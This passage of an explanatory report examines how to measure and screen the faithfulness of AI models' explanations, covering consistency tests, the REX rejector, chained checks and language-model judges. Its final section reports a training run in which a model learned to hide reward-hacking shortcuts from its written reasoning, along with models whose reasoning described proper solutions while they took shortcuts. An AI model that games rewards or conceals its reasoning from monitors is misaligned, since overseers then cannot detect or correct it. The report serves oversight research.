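Zhao and Daumé summarise these gains as an improvement in faithfulness of 1.5% to 9.7%, but the figures are differences in F1 points and can't be compared with the percentages for consistency. The gains may not reflect faithfulness at all. The original models had F1 scores of 93% to 94% at detecting fake reviews, so any explanation that helped the student recognise fake reviews would also help it imitate those models. The experiment can't separate this effect from any gain due to information about the model's own reasons.

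### Whether a faithful explanation must be consistent

Zhao and Daumé argue that a faithful explanation cannot support an answer and its opposite equally, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness. Their argument clearly holds when an explanation states a rule without exceptions, as the bank's income explanation does.

A low PEX score is weaker evidence. Suppose a model calls a review fake because the review praises everything, and its explanation is "The review praises everything." The model's answer already takes this into account, so repeating it should not change the answer's probability. A perfectly faithful explanation could therefore have a PEX of about zero. If the model was already 99.9% certain, added text can also lower its confidence by more than it can raise it. So the finding that 62% to 86% of explanations had negative scores doesn't show that all of them were unfaithful.

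Two explanations can contradict each other even when both are faithful. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, a model answers two questions about the same picture. It answers that the picture contains an animal "because there is a dog in the image", but that it does not contain a Husky because there is no dog. If the model detected the dog when processing one question and missed it when processing the other, both explanations are faithful, and the fault lies in how the model makes decisions. A contradiction therefore shows that something is wrong with the model or its explanations, but does not show which of them is at fault.

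### Why consistency is not enough

An unfaithful explanation can pass a consistency check. Suppose the classifier in the woodwind example rejects "piano" only because the photograph shows a park, where pianos are rare, but the explanation still names the woodwinds. When the program queries the classifier about woodwind instruments, the classifier detects them and outputs "entailment". FTC gives the explanation a high score, although the park was the real reason for the original output.

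Because of this gap, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes and still make them agree. A model that has passed so far might also prove inconsistent on the next edit. They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, whereas a test of the model's internal workings would be more like a lie detector.

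To show that the tests are not interchangeable, they ran eight on the same 11 models. For LLaMA 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1%, when a suggested answer served as a hint, to 65%, when the test inserted words into the input. Some of this spread is expected, because the hint test was applied to chains of thought and the insertion test to explanations written after the answer. The results for the older GPT-2 are more revealing. It almost never changed its answers, which counts as faithful in some tests and unfaithful in others, so on e-SNLI it passed 100% of the hint and paraphrasing tests and 0% of the tests that cut short, blanked out or corrupted its reasoning.

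A more recent test has a similar weakness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits an explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives it to the model with the original question. If the model switches to that answer, the test counts the original explanation as faithful. But a model that switches its answer to match any explanation it is given would pass regardless of what led to its first answer.

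Getting the same answer repeatedly is not evidence of faithfulness either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions, ten times each. They also removed the clinical concepts that the model had cited, one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and the more often a model repeated its answer, the less often a removal changed it (a correlation of −0.466). They suggest that such models rely on stable shortcuts. However, a model with several good reasons for its answer would also repeat it, and would keep it if one were removed.

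Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is more serious under some definitions of faithfulness than others. Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict related answers, so they count agreement between the explanation and the model's other answers as part of faithfulness. But anyone who wants to know what produced the answer to one particular input needs evidence about how the model processed that input.

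Measures such as CC-SHAP try to provide some of this evidence by comparing the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* that a model can do well on PEX while its answer and its explanation depend on different words. They trained two Llama models to write explanations that depend on the same words as the answers, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. It did not carry over between the two attribution methods they used, LIME and layer integrated gradients, so an explanation can match the answer according to one method but not the other.

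## Rejecting poor explanations before people see them

Developers can use any score for explanations as a screen by withholding explanations that score below a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more bad explanations but also more good ones. Faithfulness checks and logic checks detect different faults, so combining them can reduce the share of bad explanations that reach people much more than a single check would. Developers can combine them by training a program on several scores at once or by running the checks one after another. However, if a model learns to pass the screen, its faults may become harder to detect instead of being corrected.

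### How REX decides what to withhold

Systems that withhold a model's uncertain predictions are well established, but they don't check its explanations. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* that a model can be confident and correct for the wrong reasons. Their system, REX ("rejector of low-quality explanations"), scores each explanation. If the score is below a threshold, REX withholds both the explanation and the prediction, and a person makes the decision instead.

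REX works on attributions and bases its score on three inputs:

- **The attribution itself**, with one number for each feature.
- **Faithfulness.** A program alters the features that the attribution scores as zero and records the average change *a* in the model's probability. It then does the same for all the other features, which gives the average change *b*.
- **Stability.** The program runs the attribution method ten times on the same input and averages the correlation between the results and the original attribution.

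A faithful attribution should have a small *a* and a large *b*. REX converts both to a scale on which higher is better and combines them:

sufficiency = *e*^(−*a*),  necessity = 1 − *e*^(−*b*)

faithfulness = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity)

For example, if *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, sufficiency is 0.90, necessity is 0.39 and faithfulness is 0.55. Faithfulness is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for the other.

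A classifier then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these inputs belong to good explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues used a support vector machine, a fairly simple method that looks for a boundary between two groups. People can label the examples and also flag individual features whose numbers look wrong. REX uses these flags to create extra training examples by slightly changing numbers that should not affect the verdict. This improved the results by only about 2%.

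The researchers suggest setting the threshold to reject either a fixed share of explanations, such as the share that staff have time to handle, or a share equal to the proportion that people labelled as bad in the training data. The first option limits what even a perfect classifier could achieve. If 35 of every 100 explanations are bad and staff can take over only 20 cases, at least 15 bad explanations will reach users.

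### Results with simulated labels

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX on five datasets with labels produced by a program. They compared it with four simpler screens. One rejects unfamiliar inputs, one rejects uncertain predictions, and one rejects unfamiliar attributions. The fourth is an adapted version of PASTA, a model trained to imitate people's ratings of explanations. The table shows the AUROC, here the chance that a screen scores a random good explanation above a random bad one:

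| Dataset | Share of bad explanations | REX | Best simpler screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 33% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Sleeping or awake | 60% | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Celebrity photographs | 33% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Income (Adult) | 27% | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Reoffending (Compas) | 43% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The model's confidence was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. On the sleep data, its more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. The screen that rejects uncertain predictions had an AUROC of 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and would have removed mostly good explanations.

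### Labels that repeat the inputs

REX's high scores are less impressive than they look, because the program calculated the labels from the same information that REX receives. An explanation counted as good only if it met three conditions:

- It was not among the 10% least faithful.
- It was not among the 10% least stable.
- It was plausible, meaning that it agreed with more than half of a list of features that should or should not matter.

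REX takes faithfulness, stability and the attribution itself as inputs, and the plausibility rule uses only the attribution. For the reoffending data, the rule listed two features that should not matter, race and sex. An attribution was plausible only if more than half of the listed features had a score of zero, which here meant both. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore shows that a classifier can relearn a known rule from about 800 examples, though a developer who knew the rule could apply it directly.

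The researchers also tested versions of REX that judge explanations by a single criterion. The table shows the AUROC in five of these tests. In some, they changed the share of explanations that counted as unfaithful or unstable, or had a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge plausibility:

| Test | Faithfulness only | Stability only | Plausibility only | REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, standard labels | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
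| Sleep, 5% instead of 10% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Breast cancer, 20% instead of 10% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Breast cancer, language model's labels | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Income, language model's labels | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

In four of the five tests, a single criterion did about as well as REX or better, and the best criterion depended on how the researchers had made the labels. For example, when they labelled more explanations bad for being unfaithful, the faithfulness score alone matched REX on the breast cancer data. REX did clearly better on the income data, and with the standard labels it beat the plausibility version by at least 13% on average. But a classifier that receives every part of a combined label should beat one that receives a single part. A fairer test would keep the combined labels but hide the faithfulness and stability scores from the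 classifier. None of the published versions does this.

The plausibility rule, like the loan officers' underlining, penalises true explanations of bad models. If a model does use race and sex to predict reoffending, the program labels a correct attribution "low quality". Withholding the prediction protects the person concerned, because someone else then makes the decision. But the developer learns only that REX rejected an explanation, not that the model uses race. Anyone who runs such a screen should record which criterion an explanation failed, and treat a faithful but implausible explanation as a warning about the model.

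### Ratings from football fans

A second test used labels from people, which REX could not simply calculate from its inputs. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model on 21,337 shots from four European football leagues to estimate the probability that a shot becomes a goal. They generated attributions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league. The attributions covered five features that people could check in a diagram, such as the distance to the goal and the goalkeeper's position.

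The researchers recruited 175 people who watch and play football. Each person rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5, and every explanation received five ratings. The researchers then removed careless participants and explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly, which left 718 explanations. They labelled an explanation bad if its average rating was below 3.

REX reached a modest AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for PASTA and between 0.39 and 0.49 for the other three screens. If REX's scores for good and bad explanations follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 10% of the good explanations would reject only about 22% of the bad ones. The task was also easier than it would be in practice, because nearly a third of the explanations had been removed, many of them because raters disagreed about them.

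Participants rated how closely each explanation matched the way they would explain the predicted probability, so the ratings measured plausibility, not faithfulness. The experiment therefore shows that REX can predict, to some extent, which explanations people will find plausible.

### Two checks in series

A developer can run separate checks instead of training one classifier on several scores, and withhold any explanation that fails at least one check. Suppose a bank's system produces 1,000 explanations, of which 650 are faithful and logical, 200 are unfaithful but logical, 100 are faithful but illogical, and 50 are unfaithful and illogical. The faithfulness check flags 70% of unfaithful explanations and 10% of faithful ones. The logic check flags 80% of illogical explanations and 5% of logical ones. Assume for now that the checks err independently.

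An unfaithful but logical explanation passes the faithfulness check 30% of the time and the logic check 95% of the time, so it passes both with a probability of 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%. That lets through 57 of the 200. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| | Before screening | Passed by logic check | Passed by faithfulness check | Passed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 650 | 618 | 585 | 556 |
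| Only unfaithful | 200 | 190 | 60 | 57 |
| Only illogical | 100 | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| Both faults | 50 | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **838** | **750** | **634** |
| **Share that are bad** | **35%** | **26%** | **22%** | **12%** |

Used alone, each check misses nearly all the explanations that have only the other fault. The logic check removes 80 of the 100 explanations that are illogical but faithful. It removes only 10 of the 200 that are unfaithful but logical, and it does so by accident.

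The two checks also wrongly stop 94 sound explanations, about one in seven. These are about a quarter of the 366 explanations that the checks flag, so the bank should not treat a flag as proof of a fault. A US lender could not simply withhold the flagged notices, because the law requires it to give reasons for a refusal. Someone would have to review those cases and write accurate reasons.

The order of the checks can affect how much computation they take, but not which explanations pass. Running the faithfulness check first leaves 750 explanations for the logic check, while running the logic check first leaves 838 for the faithfulness check. The bank should generally start with the check that takes less computation per explanation, unless the other one removes many more explanations.

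These error rates are optimistic. Under the bell-curve assumption, a check that flags 70% of bad explanations and 10% of good ones has an AUROC of about 0.90. If the faithfulness check were only as accurate as REX was on the football ratings, it would flag 22% of unfaithful explanations, and the share of bad explanations among those that passed both checks would be 24% instead of 12%. Logic checks can also reject far more than 5% of good explanations, since VeriCoT accepted only 15% to 45% of chains of thought. If the bank's logic check flagged 60% of logical explanations, only 234 of the 650 sound ones would pass both checks.

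### When both checks make the same mistakes

The two checks are independent if, among explanations with the same faults, the result of one gives no information about the result of the other. For the 50 explanations with both faults, the faithfulness check misses 30% and the logic check misses 20%, so if the checks are independent, 6%, or three explanations, pass both. If instead the faithfulness check missed every explanation the logic check missed, ten would pass both.

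In this example, correlated errors make little difference to the overall result because most bad explanations have only one fault, and only one of the checks tests for it. Between 9% and 14% of the explanations that pass both checks are bad, no matter how the errors are related within each group.

Correlation between errors matters much more when two checks test for the same fault. Suppose the bank replaced the logic check with another faithfulness check that also misses 30% of unfaithful explanations. If the errors were independent, about 23 of the 250 unfaithful explanations would pass both checks. If both checks missed the same ones, 75 would pass, as many as with one check.

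Using two measures that disagree is not enough to solve the problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* ranked models' self-explanations by two faithfulness measures and kept the highest-ranked ones as examples for later prompts. The measures disagreed substantially about which to keep, and selecting explanations this way improved the models' accuracy only slightly on average. Disagreement shows that the measures make some different errors, but not which measure is right. Rejecting every explanation that either measure scores poorly also discards more of the sound ones than using a single measure would.

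Vague explanations could pass both faithfulness and logical checks if those checks pass whatever they cannot test. For example, "Several aspects of the application fell short of our standards" doesn't identify an input that a program could remove to test its effect on the decision, or contain an inference that a solver could refute. A screen should therefore label such explanations "could not test" and send them to a person.

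### A two-stage filter for feature descriptions

Poor automatic descriptions are particularly common for the features of sparse autoencoders, the tools that break a model's activations into labelled parts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model to write feature descriptions, using existing ones from the public website Neuronpedia. They first checked 200 random features of one autoencoder by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate description.

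To remove the rest, Meng and colleagues built a filter with two stages. In both, the language model Qwen3-30B reads the description and a set of strongly activating texts, with the most active word marked:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Texts shown | Up to 12 | The first 8 of these |
| Do the marked words have the same role? (1 to 5) | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Is the description specific? (1 to 5) | At least 3 | At least 4 |
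| Share of texts that the description fits | At least 75% | At least 87.5% |

For their strictest test sets, the researchers required a score of 5 on both scales. The instructions tell Qwen to give low scores to labels such as "important words", which would fit almost any text.

To check the filter, Meng and colleagues read 50 random descriptions that had passed. They found the marked texts "generally coherent" and the descriptions consistent with them, but did not report how many were. Even if all 50 were correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. They also did not report how many good descriptions the filter rejected.

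Because so few descriptions are good, even a filter with low error rates can pass almost as many bad ones as good ones. Suppose a filter passes 90% of good descriptions and 10% of bad ones. Of 1,000 descriptions, 115 are good and 885 are bad, so the filter passes about 104 good ones and 89 bad ones. This means 46% of the descriptions that pass are bad. A second stage with the same error rates would reduce this to 9% if its errors were independent of the first stage's, but it would not help if it passed the same bad descriptions. Meng and colleagues' two stages use the same language model and overlapping texts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

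The same language model also judged the final results. It compared each new description with the one from Neuronpedia and counted them as agreeing if they were synonyms, if one was broader than the other (as "animals" is broader than "dogs"), or if they were strongly associated. The best version of SAEVerbalizer agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3% of ordinary test features, compared with 1.6% for the same model before training. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia does not establish that a description is correct, and Qwen could miss the same error both when filtering descriptions and when judging the results.

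### Language models as judges of explanations

Language models' verdicts on explanations can sometimes closely match people's. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) wrote a marking scheme for explanations, modelled on those teachers use for essays. It consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an explanation gives a reason and evidence, and whether it is grammatical, concise, coherent and plausible. Two experts and six language models applied the scheme to 920 explanations.

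The researchers designed their own agreement measure because the questions build on one another. Agreement among the experts was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the detailed questions. GPT-4o, the model that came closest to the experts, scored 0.841 and 0.86. The language models tended to label explanations as "justification", the most common category, which may have inflated their scores. On a second measure designed to correct for this, GPT-4o scored 0.476. The two measures use different scales, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, but the first result evidently made GPT-4o look more reliable than it was.

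A judge can also agree with people on most explanations and still miss the bad ones. If 5% of explanations are bad, a judge that approves every explanation agrees with people 95% of the time but rejects none of the bad ones. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues' experiment showed signs of this problem. Few explanations were bad, and it was mostly the human experts who judged that an explanation lacked a basic part. Anyone who plans to use a language model to screen explanations should therefore measure the share of bad explanations it flags, separately from its overall agreement with people.

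Even a screen that imitated the experts perfectly would not detect unfaithful explanations, because Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left faithfulness out of the scheme. They wanted it to apply to explanations by people as well as by models. The most common fault in the language models' explanations was wordiness. A screen based on this scheme would reject a long, true account of the loan refusal and accept the short, false one about income.

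In *Automated Assessment of Fidelity and Interpretability* (2024), Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai used language models to judge GPT-3.5's explanations and also tested GPT-3.5 itself. They had GPT-3.5 decide whether tweets supported or opposed something and explain its answers. One language model checked whether the sentences in each explanation contradicted each other. A separate test made changes to the tweet that should not matter and measured whether the explanation stayed the same. The researchers called this faithfulness, although it is closer to stability.

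One version of the prompt asked GPT-3.5 for explanations that were true to what it thought. With four examples in the prompt, this request raised the score for consistency between sentences from 0.62 to 0.81 but lowered the "faithfulness" score from 0.67 to 0.50. Screening only for contradictions would therefore have favoured the prompt with the lower "faithfulness" score.

### When the screen becomes a target

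Letting the model try again after a rejection can make a screen much weaker. In the example with two checks, an unfaithful but logical explanation has a 28.5% chance of passing both. Suppose the bank's model never gives the true reason for a certain refusal but writes a new explanation whenever the screen rejects one. If each attempt has the same chance of passing, there is an 81% chance that at least one of five will pass. A bank that allows retries should therefore limit them and record how many each explanation needed.

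Training can have a stronger effect, because the model learns which explanations pass. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an accidental case of this at Google. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn a reward without properly solving the task, such as code that passes the tests but does not work otherwise. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

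Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the model's solutions. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from 11. A monitor that searched the reasoning for admissions would then have found fewer shortcuts even though the model was taking more.

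The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A penalty can have a similar effect without targeting admissions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before training. The models still learned to take shortcuts, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. Perhaps such reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

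Training towards a measure does not always backfire. In the FaithMATE experiments, it usually improved other faithfulness scores too. The result may differ from Google's because these scores depend on the model's answers, so rewording the reasoning alone may not be enough to improve them. Google's penalty applied to the wording, so the model could avoid it by leaving out the admission.

The plausibility part of REX has the same weakness as that penalty. If a bank trained a system to write explanations that REX accepts, the system could learn to leave out race or the postcode while the model kept using them. The bank could still use plausibility to decide which cases a person should review, but it should keep the plausibility score out of training. It should also keep at least one faithfulness test out of training, so that it can check whether explanations become more faithful as the pass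 rate rises.
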